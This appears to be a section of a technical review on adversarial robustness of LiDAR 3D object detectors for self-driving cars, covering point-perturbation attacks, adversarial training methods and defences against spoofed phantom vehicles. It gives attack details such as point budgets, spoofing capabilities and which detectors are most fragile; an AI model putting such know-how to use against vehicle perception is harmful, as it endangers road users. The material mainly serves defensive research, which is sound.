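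None of these attacks is constrained to the laser's rays. Zhang, Hou and Yuan argue that the attacks are plausible because range errors, bad weather and interference from other LiDARs also move, remove and add points. They also cite *3D-VField* (2022), which trains detectors on objects that an attack has deformed along the rays. For a defence against spoofing, step 3 should apply the ray and budget limits described earlier.

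Step 5 can use the loss on the altered scans alone, the sum of the losses on the clean and altered scans, or a weighted sum of the two. Including the clean loss adds little computation when the attack takes a single step from the clean scan, because the pass that computes this loss also supplies the gradient for the attack. The update then takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

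### Why gradients mislead in voxel detectors

Many voxel detectors describe a voxel by the mean of its points. For a voxel V with N points p₁ to p_N, the feature and the gradient for each point are

$$f_V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_V}$$

The gradient is the same for every point in a voxel, so PGD moves them all together and can't change the shape they form. The deletion attack has the same problem, because all the points in a voxel get the same score. Dividing by N also favours points that are alone in their voxels, whether or not they matter most to the detector.

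Moving points into other voxels causes larger errors, because the gradient doesn't account for points changing voxels. Suppose a voxel runs from 20.00 to 20.05 metres and contains points at 20.010, 20.030 and 20.045, with a mean of 20.028. If the gradient indicates that a higher mean raises the loss, PGD moves all three points 1 centimetre farther out, which would raise the mean by 1 centimetre if they all stayed in the voxel. But the last point is now at 20.055, in the next voxel. The mean of the other two is 20.030, less than 2 millimetres above the original, and a voxel that may have been empty now contains a point.

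Zhang, Hou and Yuan measured the effect on SECOND, a voxel detector, on KITTI. When they left the points assigned to their old voxels, PGD with a 10-centimetre limit hardly worked, and SECOND kept 98.6% of its clean mAP. When they reassigned the points to voxels, as a real detector would, SECOND kept 93.8%. With a 7-centimetre limit, its mAP under attack was 103.2% of its clean mAP. They then moved the points in the opposite direction, which should have lowered the loss according to the gradient. At 10 centimetres, this left SECOND with 70.8% of its clean mAP.

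They used the reversed direction in their later attacks on voxel detectors because it worked, but did not explain why it worked. Reversing the shifts did far more damage with voxels 5 or 10 centimetres wide, but the original direction did more with voxels 16 or 20 centimetres wide. This fits the boundary problem, since fewer points leave a large voxel. They did not test random shifts of the same length, so scattering the points may alone have caused part of the drop to 70.8%.

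A training attack shouldn't rely on either direction. At each step, it could try both, sort the points into voxels again, and keep the version with the higher loss. This takes two extra forward passes but prevents the attack from making the scan easier without the experimenter noticing.

### Eight detectors before adversarial training

The table gives mAP ratios for the eight detectors Zhang, Hou and Yuan tested. The "own gradients" columns show results under PGD attacks that move points by up to 10 centimetres. The "strongest attack" column shows the lowest ratio they report across attacks that move points within the same limit, including attacks computed on other networks. The deletion attack removes 2% of the points, and each added point can shift by up to 30 centimetres.

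| Detector | Input | KITTI, moved, own gradients | KITTI, moved, strongest attack | KITTI, deleted | KITTI, added | Waymo, moved, own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Voxels | 70.8% | 41.9% | 67.9% | 85.5% | 72.3% |
| Voxel-RCNN | Voxels | 80.2% | 47.8% | 64.8% | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| PDV | Voxels | 61.6% | 48.9% | 48.1% | 64.1% | 84.4% |
| Part-A² | Voxels | 75.1% | 44.1% | 64.5% | 92.6% | 89.3% |
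| PV-RCNN | Voxels and points | 49.8% | 37.7% | 63.2% | 90.6% | 72.4% |
| 3DSSD | Points | 19.1% | 19.1% | 57.8% | 68.3% | 16.3% |
| PointRCNN | Points | 14.4% | 14.4% | 68.5% | 72.9% | 12.1% |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 7.3% | 7.3% | 65.1% | 89.8% | 4.9% |

Attacks that use a voxel detector's own gradients make it look much more robust than it is. Zhang, Hou and Yuan also computed shifts on an unrelated PointNet++ segmentation network, and these reduced SECOND's ratio to 48.1% with PGD and 41.9% with a momentum variant of PGD. The transferred attack probably worked better because PointNet++ processes points directly, which gives each point its own gradient.

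The strongest attacks also remove most of the apparent differences between the voxel detectors. Their ratios range from 62 to 80% when attacked with their own gradients, but only from 42 to 49% under the strongest attack on each. The voxel detectors still do better than the point and pillar detectors, though a stronger attack might narrow that gap too.

PDV had the best clean mAP on KITTI but was the least robust to deleted and added points. Zhang, Hou and Yuan suggest it was less robust because it uses the number of points in each proposed box when setting the box's confidence. The numbers of parameters and processing stages had little effect on robustness.

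They also conclude that detectors are more robust on Waymo, perhaps because its scans are denser. When points are moved, the average ratio rises from 47.3% on KITTI to 55.2% on Waymo, but the three weakest detectors do slightly worse on Waymo.

The attack that adds points has a search problem like the one in the LiDAR-SHIELD results. It reduced 3DSSD's mAP on KITTI from 71.5 to 45.3 when the added points could shift by up to 10 centimetres, but only to 59.2 when they could shift by up to 1 metre. Zhang, Hou and Yuan suggest that points interfere less when they move farther, but the 1-metre limit also allowed the smaller shifts that had worked better.

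### Why two studies disagree about PointPillars

Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that PointPillars lost 93% of its mAP on KITTI when they moved the points in its input, but Chandorkar and colleagues later found pillar detectors much more robust than voxel detectors against the same kind of attack. On Waymo, which both studies used, PointPillars lost 95% of its mAP in the earlier study and 9.4% of its average precision for cars in the later one, where CenterPoint, a voxel detector, lost 91.0%. The disagreement therefore can't be due to the choice of dataset.

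Zhang, Hou and Yuan traced the weakness to the offsets that PointPillars appends to each point's coordinates. When they trained a version without the offsets from the pillar's centre and from the mean of its points, it kept 64.3% of its mAP under the 10-centimetre attack. This fell to 25.2% when they restored only the offset from the mean, and to 11.6% when they restored only the offset from the centre. Changing the width of the pillars made little difference, since the detector kept less than 8% of its mAP at every width from 8 to 20 centimetres.

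The likely explanation is the scale of the offsets. In a pillar 16 centimetres wide, the horizontal offset from the centre can only range from −8 to +8 centimetres, so a shift of 5 centimetres is large, whereas it is tiny in coordinates that run over 70 metres. Removing the offsets could therefore be a simple defence, but Zhang, Hou and Yuan give only the ratios for this experiment, so it is unknown how this would affect clean accuracy.

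An attacker needs PointPillars' own gradients to exploit this weakness. Under the PGD attack transferred from the segmentation network, PointPillars kept 80.2% of its mAP, the highest ratio of all eight detectors. Even within the 2022 study, therefore, the ranking of pillar and voxel detectors reverses when the attack changes.

Chandorkar and colleagues' attack lowers a confidence score that combines the class probability with the overlap of the predicted box, instead of raising the whole detection loss. It probably exposed the weakness of the voxel detectors but not that of PointPillars. Running both attacks on the same trained model with the same distance limit would test this explanation. One successful attack is enough to show that a detector is fragile, so a defender should treat PointPillars as fragile to moved points.

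### Rotating the input

Rotating each scan by 22.5 degrees before detection, then rotating the resulting boxes back, is a defence that takes much less computation than retraining. The rotation puts the points into different voxels, which disrupts shifts that an attacker has tuned to the original grid. Zhang, Hou and Yuan first tested it on scans they had attacked without accounting for the rotation. The average mAP ratio of the eight detectors rose from 47.3% to 59.9%, and that of PointPillars from 7.3% to 59.5%.

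When the attacker computed the shifts on the rotated scan, PointPillars fell back to 7.7%, and the average fell to 47.8%, almost the same as without any defence. Flipping or rescaling the scan, rounding coordinates to the nearest centimetre, deleting a random 5% of the points, and filtering outliers also gave no substantial gain. Adding random noise gave no benefit once the attack averaged the gradient over several draws of the noise.

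The rotation angle was fixed, so an informed attacker knew it exactly. A random angle for each scan would be harder to attack, but the attacker could still average the gradient over many angles. A defender who wants to use random rotation should test it against that attack first.

### Balancing the clean and attacked losses

When a detector trains on the sum of the clean and attacked losses, the larger one can dominate. Zhang, Hou and Yuan propose Balanced Adversarial Focal Training (BAFT), which recalculates the weights of the two losses as training proceeds. It first turns the losses into two shares that add up to 1:

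$$p_{\text{clean}} = \frac{e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}}{e^{-L_{\text{clean}}}+e^{-L_{\text{adv}}}}, \qquad p_{\text{adv}} = 1-p_{\text{clean}}$$

A high share means that the detector already does comparatively well on those scans. BAFT then borrows the form of the focal loss to give more weight to the harder ones. For k equal to clean or adv,

$$\tilde w_k = -(1-p_k)^{\gamma}\log p_k + \zeta, \qquad w_k = \frac{\tilde w_k}{\tilde w_{\text{clean}}+\tilde w_{\text{adv}}}$$

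and the detector trains on

$$L_{\text{total}} = w_{\text{clean}}L_{\text{clean}} + w_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}$$

Zhang, Hou and Yuan set γ to 2 and ζ to 0.5. Suppose the clean loss is 1 and the attacked loss is 2. The shares are then 0.731 and 0.269, and the weights before normalisation are

$$\tilde w_{\text{clean}} = 0.269^2 \times 0.313 + 0.5 = 0.523$$

$$\tilde w_{\text{adv}} = 0.731^2 \times 1.313 + 0.5 = 1.202$$

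Dividing each by their sum, 1.725, gives weights of about 0.30 for the clean scans and 0.70 for the attacked ones. The total loss is about 1.70.

The constant ζ keeps BAFT from giving the easier scans too little weight. Without it, the weights in this example would be 0.03 and 0.97. Only the difference between the losses affects the weights, so losses of 5 and 6 would also give 0.30 and 0.70. BAFT is therefore sensitive to the scale of the detector's loss. Multiplying every loss by ten would turn a difference of 1 into a difference of 10 and shift almost all the weight to the attacked scans. Anyone using BAFT on a new detector should check the typical size of the two losses before copying ζ and γ.

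### Results of adversarial training

The table compares mAP on KITTI for ordinary training, conventional adversarial training (AT) and BAFT under attacks that move points. The attacks at test time used PGD with a limit of 10 centimetres.

| Detector | Clean, ordinary | Clean, AT | Clean, BAFT | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, AT | Attacked, BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 49.3 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
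| Voxel-RCNN | 74.4 | 73.2 | 76.6 | 59.7 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| PDV | 75.9 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 87.6 | 76.6 |
| Part-A² | 74.9 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 56.2 | 83.3 | 82.1 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 67.5 |
| 3DSSD | 71.5 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 13.6 | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 10.5 | 38.4 | 35.2 |
| PointPillars | 67.2 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 4.9 | 47.2 | 44.9 |

Adversarial training appears to help every detector, but some of the gains can't be real robustness. After conventional adversarial training, SECOND scores 85.0 mAP under attack and only 65.6 on clean scans. The attack failed, since it should have lowered mAP but raised it by 19 points.

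After BAFT, all four voxel detectors score higher under attack than on clean scans, and none of the other four do. The reversed shifts probably caused this. According to the gradient, these shifts lower the loss, and they harmed the ordinary detectors only because that gradient was unreliable. A detector trained on shifted points may have a more reliable gradient, and the reversed shifts would then help it. The shifts also depend on the labelled boxes, so a detector could learn to use the pattern of movement to locate objects.

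The results for PointPillars, PV-RCNN, 3DSSD and PointRCNN are more believable. Adversarial training raises PointPillars' score under attack from 4.9 to 47.2 and lowers its score on clean scans by 2.5 points. But the training attacks were weak. To save time, Zhang, Hou and Yuan used a single gradient step and a limit of 5 centimetres, while the test attacks used 40 steps and a limit of 10 centimetres. They don't give the length of the single step. If it was one thirtieth of the limit, as in their test attacks, it moved each point by less than 2 millimetres, and most of the movement would have come from PGD's random start. Training a detector on random shifts of up to 5 centimetres would show how much the gradient step contributed.

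Training on single-step attacks can also cause gradient masking. Transferred attacks, which exposed SECOND's vulnerability before training, would be a good way to check for this, but Zhang, Hou and Yuan report none against the trained detectors. These detectors' scores are therefore best read as upper limits on their robustness.

With point deletion, adversarial training raised the average mAP under attack from 45.0 to 51.2, and BAFT raised it to 51.3. Clean mAP also rose, from 72.1 to 72.7 with adversarial training and to 74.3 with BAFT. Real scans often lack points because of occlusion and dark surfaces, so training on deletions may also work as ordinary data augmentation. SECOND trained on deletions with BAFT gained 3.1 percentage points on scans with missing laser beams and 3.6 on scans where each object had lost half its points.

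Training on added points was less reliable. The average under attack fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.3, because the two point-based detectors got much worse. Clean mAP fell from 71.5 to 36.0 for 3DSSD and from 72.6 to 36.9 for PointRCNN. Across the other six detectors, the average under attack rose from 62.5 to 69.3. With BAFT, clean mAP fell less, to 54.7 for 3DSSD and 63.1 for PointRCNN, but the loss was still large. The added points could shift by at most 5 centimetres in training, but the scores of the ordinary detectors match those from tests with a 1-metre limit, so the test attack could use many positions that were not covered in training.

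BAFT's clearest benefit is on clean scans, where it beat conventional adversarial training for all eight detectors and all three attacks. For the attack that moves points, average clean mAP was 72.4 with BAFT and 70.2 with conventional training, but average mAP under attack was lower with BAFT, at 61.7 versus 63.3. The right baseline for judging BAFT's changing weights is a simple sum of the clean and attacked losses, which Zhang, Hou and Yuan also tried on PDV. BAFT beat the simple sum by 0.75 points on clean scans and 4.1 points under attack, though the second gain is hard to interpret because PDV's score under attack is higher than its clean score. A defender could start with the simple sum and use BAFT only if one loss dominates.

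They trained a separate detector for each kind of attack and report no tests of a detector against attacks it wasn't trained on. A car needs a single detector that withstands all of them, so the hybrid training used for classifiers would be a natural next experiment.

### Curriculum-guided training of PointPillars

A strong attack early in training can make the loss fluctuate instead of settling. In *Curriculum-Guided Adversarial Learning for Enhanced Robustness in 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025) therefore begin with easy scans and introduce attacks later. They estimate each scan's difficulty from the number of object classes, the number of points in each class, and the accuracy of a PointPillars model they had already trained on nuScenes.

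They also add a block between PointPillars' 2D network and its output layers. It contains Gaussian units, whose output is largest when the input x is close to a learned centre c and falls off as

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ sets the width. Training has three stages:

1. Train PointPillars on clean scans, from easy to hard, with the new block frozen.
2. Train PointPillars and the block together, alternating clean and attacked scans.
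3. Freeze PointPillars and train only the block on attacked scans.

The attack takes one gradient step. It shifts nearby points and points on objects more than distant points and background. The shifts grow when the detector's loss falls and shrink when it rises, so the attacks get harder as the detector improves. Adjusting the size this way gave at least 0.9 points more mAP than keeping it fixed.

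Huang, Xie and colleagues report that their method improves mAP by 0.8 to 2.5 points over conventional training. But most of the reported robustness comes from the Gaussian block. When they increased the size of the shifts from 1 to 10 on their scale, ordinary PointPillars lost 47.2 points of mAP. With the block but no adversarial training, it lost 3.5 points, and with the complete method it lost 2.8. In a separate comparison of versions with the block, adversarial training reduced the drop from 6.3 to 4.8 points.

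A large gain in robustness from a change in architecture is a common sign of gradient masking. A Gaussian unit's output is almost flat far from its centre. At 4σ, it has fallen to about 0.03% of its peak, so very little gradient passes through. Huang, Xie and colleagues tested only single-step attacks, which they acknowledge as a limitation, and computed these partly from the gradients of two other networks. A convincing test would use a multi-step attack with gradients computed through the block itself, or replace the Gaussian with a smoother function when computing the gradient.

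They also pasted extra cars, cyclists and pedestrians into the KITTI scans, which raised the mAP of every detector they tested by at least 15 points. They note that some of these objects overlap the ground or stand in illogical places. If the ATLAS explanation for phantom objects is correct, this augmentation could make a detector more likely to report spoofed vehicles. The method should therefore also be tested against injection attacks before anyone uses it to defend against spoofing.

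### Adversarial training for fog

Adversarial training may also help a detector in weather that its training data lacks. Batten and Lomuscio tested this with PointRCNN in *Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training* (2025). OOD, or "out of distribution", means data unlike the training set. They trained on 3,469 clear-weather scans and tested on 1,847 clear and 1,732 foggy scans from the Seeing Through Fog dataset.

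Fog weakens the echo from a real object and adds a false one from the droplets. If the false echo is stronger, the LiDAR records a point close to the sensor. The strongest echo from the fog comes from nearly the same distance in every direction, so these points form a ring around the car. A physics-based simulation of this effect requires a separate numerical integration for each point.

Batten and Lomuscio use a cheaper approximation. They score each point by its intensity I and its distance from the sensor,

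$$S(p) = \frac{I}{\exp(\lVert p\rVert)}$$

and pull the points with the lowest scores inward along their rays to a fixed distance, with some random noise. That distance is where the laser beam and the receiver's field of view first overlap completely. If distance is in metres, every extra metre divides the score by about 2.7, so the method mostly moves the farthest points, and brightness matters much less.

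The next step is an adversarial attack on the whole scan. Each coordinate can change by at most 0.1% of its value, so a point 20 metres away moves by at most 2 centimetres. Intensity stays unchanged because attacking it as well gave worse results. The attack raises only the losses of PointRCNN's first stage, which separates objects from background and proposes boxes.

The scores below are average precision at medium difficulty. The simulation is an earlier physical model of fog.

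| Training data | Car, clear | Car, fog | Cyclist, clear | Cyclist, fog | Pedestrian, clear | Pedestrian, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 69.4 | 40.0 | 43.7 | 21.0 | 32.8 | 17.5 |
| Attacked only | 68.1 | 36.3 | 42.7 | 24.8 | 32.0 | 26.0 |
| Clean and simulated fog | 69.7 | 43.3 | 35.7 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 24.2 |
| Clean and attacked | 72.8 | 45.1 | 39.5 | 19.9 | 31.7 | 30.4 |

Training on both clean and attacked scans scored higher than training on clean scans and simulated fog for all three classes, in clear weather and in fog. Compared with ordinary training, it helped most with pedestrians in fog, raising their score from 17.5 to 30.4, but cyclist scores fell slightly in fog and by 4.2 points in clear weather. Batten and Lomuscio suggest that the losses on clean and attacked scans compete, which is the problem BAFT is meant to solve.

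They also tested the two parts of the method separately, without clean scans in the training data. Moving distant points inward, with no attack, gave 36.6 for cars in fog, and the attack alone gave 34.3, both worse than ordinary training. For pedestrians in fog, the attack alone raised the score to 26.4, while moving points inward left it almost unchanged at 17.4. They did not report training on clean scans together with scans that have the false fog points but no attack, so the attack's contribution to the best results is unclear. A defender who mainly wants better detection in fog should try that version first, because it takes less compute.

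## Training against phantom objects

The points of a phantom vehicle can come from a recording of a real one, so they may have exactly the right shape. To reject the phantom, a detector needs evidence other than shape, such as whether the road is visible behind the object and whether the number of points suits the distance. Training on small shifts in point positions doesn't teach a detector to use that evidence.

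### What detectors ignore

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, the team that spoofed 200 points on a VLP-16 tested whether detectors use a car's surroundings at all. They moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars in KITTI scans to 5 to 8 metres ahead of the sensor, with nothing in front of them. A fully visible car there would return about 2,000 points, so a cluster of a few dozen can't be a whole car. PointPillars, PointRCNN and the detector in Apollo 5.0 still reported every one, and their confidence almost always changed by less than 10%. Moving the points of cars from more than 30 metres away gave the same result.

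The moved cars break two physical rules. If a car returns few points because an object blocks the view, that object should be in front of it (inter-occlusion). A solid car also blocks the beams that hit it, so the road shouldn't be visible through gaps between its points (intra-occlusion).

Attacks using copied or computer-rendered car points exploited this gap. With more than 60 points, they made all three detectors report a vehicle at the chosen place, above the default confidence threshold, over 80% of the time. The success rate also rose as PointPillars and PointRCNN became more accurate during training. Unlike the comparison of nine detectors in ATLAS, this one keeps the architecture fixed. However, part of the rise may occur because a barely trained detector reports few cars of any kind.

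### Evidence that nothing is there

*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) measures the average number of points that objects return in KITTI and the number of points on a 2-by-2-metre patch of empty road.

| Distance | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Road patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 | 651 | 859 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 | 263 | 288 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 99 | 125 | 196 |
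| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 | 78 | 103 |

A phantom car of 200 points has a tenth of the points expected from a real car at 5 to 10 metres, but the expected number at 20 to 25 metres. A phantom pedestrian of 200 points already looks normal at 10 to 15 metres, so point density is weaker evidence of a phantom for pedestrians than for cars.

A real object also casts a shadow, a region behind it that the beams can't reach. If the sensor is at height H, an object of height h whose far side is at distance d casts a shadow of length

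$$l = d\,\frac{h}{H-h}$$

If the sensor is 1.8 metres above the ground, a car 1.5 metres high with its far side 10 metres away casts a shadow 50 metres long. Hau and colleagues found shadows behind 597 of 607 labelled objects. Each spoofed point removes at most one road point on its ray. This means 200 spoofed points could remove less than a quarter of the points from a road patch 5 to 10 metres away, but all the points from a patch 15 to 20 metres away.

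Intensity is more reliable against mirrors than against a spoofer, who may be able to control the brightness of the false returns. Light from a mirror phantom reflects off the mirror twice, which dims it (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, *MirrorGuard*, 2026).

### Phantoms as unlabelled negatives

The most direct training method is to paste unlabeled phantoms into scans, so that any box on them counts as a false alarm. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reports a small test of this. The team rendered 100 phantoms of 60 points each, put two into every KITTI training scan where nothing blocked the view, and retrained two detectors. The paper doesn't say whether the phantoms were labeled, but it describes the test as adversarial training, which implies they weren't.

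The success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN. Average precision on KITTI's "hard" cars, which include heavily hidden ones, dropped by more than 10%. The detectors seem to have become less likely to report any car with few points, without learning to check whether something stood in front of it. The team concluded that current designs can't learn occlusion correctly, but one experiment with a single phantom size is weak evidence for that. More varied phantoms or a different input might have worked better.

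### The same car with two labels

Phantom negatives can contradict ground-truth sampling, which Zhang and colleagues suspect of making detectors accept phantoms. Suppose a stored car has 400 points and the sensor recorded it at 18 metres. Ground-truth sampling pastes it 18 metres ahead in another scan and labels it "car". Spoofing training pastes the same points in the same place and gives them no label. If a share q of the copies has the label "car" and the scans are otherwise identical, the average cross-entropy loss is

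$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when the predicted probability p equals q. With equal numbers of each, the detector's best answer is 0.5 for every copy.

The usual way of pasting makes this worse, because it leaves the road points behind the car, while ray-casting removes them behind a phantom. The visible road is then the only difference between the two scans, and it appears with the label "car". A detector trained on both could learn to accept cars with road visible through them and reject cars with a clean shadow, even though a real car blocks the road behind it.

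A defender should therefore correct the pasted cars before adding phantoms. Each phantom used as a negative example also needs a physical fault, such as too few points for its distance with nothing blocking it, or road points showing through its body. A phantom without one should be used only for testing. This combination is a proposal based on the geometry, and it has no measured success rates.

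### Pasting cars that block the view

Several augmentation methods already correct part of the problem. *Real3D-Aug* (2022) describes the original ground-truth sampling as inserting objects unchanged and dropping only those that collide with something. *What You See is What You Get* (2019) shows a trailer that this method pasted behind a wall. Ray-casting can fix this either by culling, which removes the hidden trailer, or by drilling, which removes the part of the wall that hides it. Culling can discard too many of the added objects, while drilling keeps them but leaves vehicle-shaped holes in walls. For spoofing, the defender must also delete whatever is behind the pasted object.

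A pasted object's point density should also match its distance from the sensor. *PanoNet3D* (2020) therefore moves objects only by rotating them around the sensor, by up to 45 degrees, and removes an object's label if fewer than three of its points remain visible. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) separates ground points from obstacles to find free space for the pasted objects. It reports an 8% gain in mAP on moderately difficult KITTI objects for detectors that use the range image.

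For detectors that also use cameras, the pasted object must fit the photograph too. *MLF-DET* (2023) reports that an earlier method removed most pasted objects because it rejected any that overlapped too much in the image, and proposes occlusion-aware sampling instead. These methods aim to improve detection in ordinary scans, so their gains don't show whether a detector detects fewer phantom objects.

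### Adding the sensor's own view

An overhead map makes occlusion hard to learn. A van 12 metres away may hide most of a car at 30 metres, but the two are 18 metres apart on the map. They are adjacent in the front view, which uses the same grid as the range image.

Adding the front view as a second input isn't enough. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* rebuilt two such designs, MV3D and MVF, on top of PointPillars and found them as vulnerable as the original. Setting the front-view features to zero hardly lowered average precision, so the detectors were mostly using the other view.

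The team's alternative, sequential view fusion (SVF), makes the detector use the front view in three steps:

1. A segmentation network processes the front view and gives each point a probability of belonging to a vehicle.
2. SVF attaches that probability to the point's coordinates and intensity.
3. An ordinary detector, such as PointPillars, processes the extended points.

With 200 spoofed points, SVF cut the attack success rate from more than 95% to below 4.5%. Averaged over all the point budgets, the rate fell from about 80% to 2.3%. The team trained SVF on ordinary KITTI scans without phantom examples, yet it improved robustness far more than training on phantoms had for the same two detectors. This suggests that the choice of input matters more than the added negative examples, although the team did not report training SVF on phantoms as well.

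SVF reduces accuracy somewhat. The table shows average precision for cars on clean KITTI scans, including results for CARLO, the team's other defence.

| Detector | KITTI difficulty | Original | With CARLO | With SVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Moderate | 76.9 | 78.6 | 74.1 |
| PointPillars | Hard | 72.1 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| PointRCNN | Moderate | 78.6 | 78.6 | 76.6 |
| PointRCNN | Hard | 77.6 | 77.6 | 74.8 |

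The adaptive attack on SVF was weak because it could only rotate and move the whole phantom. It tried to raise the phantom's segmentation scores, but their average stayed below 0.2, compared with 0.73 for real vehicles. A stronger test would let PGD adjust each point along its ray, with a loss that covers both the segmentation network and the detector.

### CARLO: checking for beams that pass through

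CARLO needs no retraining because it examines the boxes after detection. Its more precise test divides each box into cells 25 centimetres wide and traces every beam through them. The score is

$$f=\frac{\text{cells that a beam crosses}}{\text{all cells in the box}}$$

A real car stops most beams at its near surface, while beams pass through much of a sparse phantom. Tracing the beams to measure this difference takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle. CARLO therefore starts with a faster test, which divides the number of points behind the detected box by the number of points in the whole wedge of space that the box spans as seen from the sensor. If the wedge contains 60 spoofed points in the box, 540 road points behind it and nothing nearer, the ratio is 0.9. Only unclear cases go on to beam tracing, so the average time falls to 8.5 milliseconds.

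CARLO reduced the mean attack success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes it removed were false, and the real vehicles it removed by mistake were all at least 40 metres away. An adaptive attack designed to shrink the phantom's box, and so leave less free space inside it, failed because it could only move the phantom as a whole.

The method doesn't carry over to pedestrians. Hau and colleagues reduced recordings of 60 pedestrians to 60 points each and found that most had a free-space score of 0, the same score as the full recordings. The faster test also gave overlapping scores for real and spoofed pedestrians.

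### Shadow-Catcher: looking behind the object

Shadow-Catcher works for smaller objects by checking the lowest 20 centimetres above the ground behind each box. Stray points do appear in real shadows, so it gives each point a weight:

$$w=0.5^{(a+b)/\alpha}$$

Here *a* rises from 0 at the object to 1 at the shadow's far end, *b* rises from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side, and α sets how fast the weight falls. The score is the average weight, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.2 or more counts as suspicious.

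Hau and colleagues added phantom cars, pedestrians and cyclists of up to 200 points to 600 scenes, 5 to 8 metres ahead. The test caught 94% of them and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects as phantoms. Their KITTI sample has about five labelled objects per scene, so if the errors were independent, roughly three scenes in ten would contain at least one false alarm. Processing takes 3 to 21 milliseconds per object on average.

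Because the score is an average, an attacker can make a real object look suspicious by adding a single point right behind it. Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second classifier, which uses the number and density of point clusters to separate phantoms from real objects with altered shadows, with about 96% accuracy. In an adaptive test, the attacker knew this classifier and could place points freely, but needed at least 200 points to make a real object with a clean shadow look like a phantom, and 200 was the most that spoofing hardware could add in 2020.

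### Learning which parts look real

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising "Wraith"*, train a separate network, the local objectness predictor (LOP), to make a similar judgement. They divide each KITTI scan into columns 1 metre square and label a column positive if it overlaps a real object's box. A small classifier, PointNet or DGCNN, learns to predict that label from the points in the column, including their intensity and distance from the sensor. When the detector reports an object, LOP classifies the columns in its box and deletes the box if too few are positive.

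LOP trains in under an hour, with no phantoms in its training data. The distance input lets it learn how dense a real surface should be. A fixed rule handles this badly because a partly hidden car can be both near and sparse. But LOP doesn't check occlusion directly, because a column 1 metre square often leaves out the object hiding the car.

LOP removed at least 70% of phantom cars in most tests, compared with less than 30% for the best earlier defence with a similar loss of accuracy. On clean scans, it raised PointPillars' precision from 79.0% to between 81.8% and 83.9%, and average precision rose slightly, so false rejections did little harm overall. The first version added more than a second per scan because it scored every column. When Xiao and colleagues built LOP into Apollo and scored only the relevant columns, detection time rose from 33 to 42 milliseconds. In simulation, the success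 rate of replayed cars against Apollo fell from 53.7% to zero.

The adaptive attack on LOP used PGD to raise the detector's confidence and LOP's scores together. Against PointPillars, LOP cut the attack's success rate from about 45% to between 12.5% and 22.2%, depending on the version. But the attack was poor even without LOP, succeeding only 9% of the time against undefended PointRCNN and 13% against undefended PV-RCNN. A replayed car with more points, optimised to raise LOP's scores, would be a harder test.

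Xiao and colleagues also retested the older defences. At the recommended threshold of 0.2, Shadow-Catcher lowered PointPillars' average precision on clean scans from 72.3% to 50.6%. One likely reason is that Hau and colleagues had used labelled boxes, while a car has only predicted ones, and a misplaced box puts the shadow in the wrong place. At a threshold of 0.4, average precision was 77.4%, higher than without the defence, which is surprising because the filter can only delete boxes.

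The retest of CARLO may be unfair. It applied the two checks separately, and its free-space check, as described, tests whether cells contain points, while the original traces beams through them. Xiao and colleagues left out SVF because of the resources needed for retraining.

### Attackers who respect occlusion

The success rates for all four defences were measured against attackers who could place at most 200 points. The CARLO paper acknowledged that an attacker with around 1,500 well-placed points could match a real vehicle, and argued that the car should then brake. Attackers have since placed more than 6,000 points in a chosen pattern on a VLP-16. The VLP-16 has a quarter as many beams as the sensor used for KITTI, so a fake car needs fewer points to be convincing.

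Distance also helps the attacker. Hau and colleagues consider their shadow test reliable only within 10 metres, because beyond that 200 points can produce both a plausible object and a plausible shadow. The hardest ATLAS phantoms have 500 to 1,000 points at 15 to 20 metres, where an average KITTI car has 405, and ray-casting gives them consistent shadows. Checking for low point density or a missing shadow would therefore not reliably detect them.

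Errors in the attacker's timing may still reveal spoofed points. On the VLP-16, these points scatter by about 10 centimetres along their rays, which would make a spoofed flat door look rough. A defender could include this scatter in the phantom negatives, but a more precise spoofer would eliminate it.

A mirror phantom has no timing errors because its returns are real measurements. However, the line from the sensor to the phantom must cross the mirror, and no direct return can come from behind the mirror's surface. Bouferroum and colleagues identify phantoms by combining these facts with the phantoms' dimmer returns over several scans. On recordings of real attacks, their method removed 96.3% of phantom points, and 98.3% of the points it removed were phantoms.

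### The cost of rejecting a real obstacle

A defence that deletes detection boxes can also delete the box around a real obstacle. Xiao and colleagues consider a few such errors acceptable because of how a typical tracker works. It needs six detections in a row to accept a new object, but keeps an existing one through 60 missed frames, or two seconds at 30 frames per second. The tracker can therefore tolerate occasional errors on an object it is already following, but if the defence rejects an unusual trailer in every frame, the tracker never accepts it.

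Shadow-Catcher sometimes mistakes real objects for phantoms, mostly when a larger object is behind a smaller one, such as a van behind a pedestrian. Hau and colleagues argue that these errors matter less because the system will still confirm that the van is real. But a car that stops just short of the van could hit the pedestrian.

The cues also fail under different conditions. A dark car may return too few points for its distance and fail a density test, but it still blocks the beams and casts a normal shadow. On a wet road, where most ground points are missing, every object seems to have a clean shadow, so phantoms pass the shadow test. Hau and colleagues saw the same failure in dry scans when a phantom stood where the sensor had recorded no ground.

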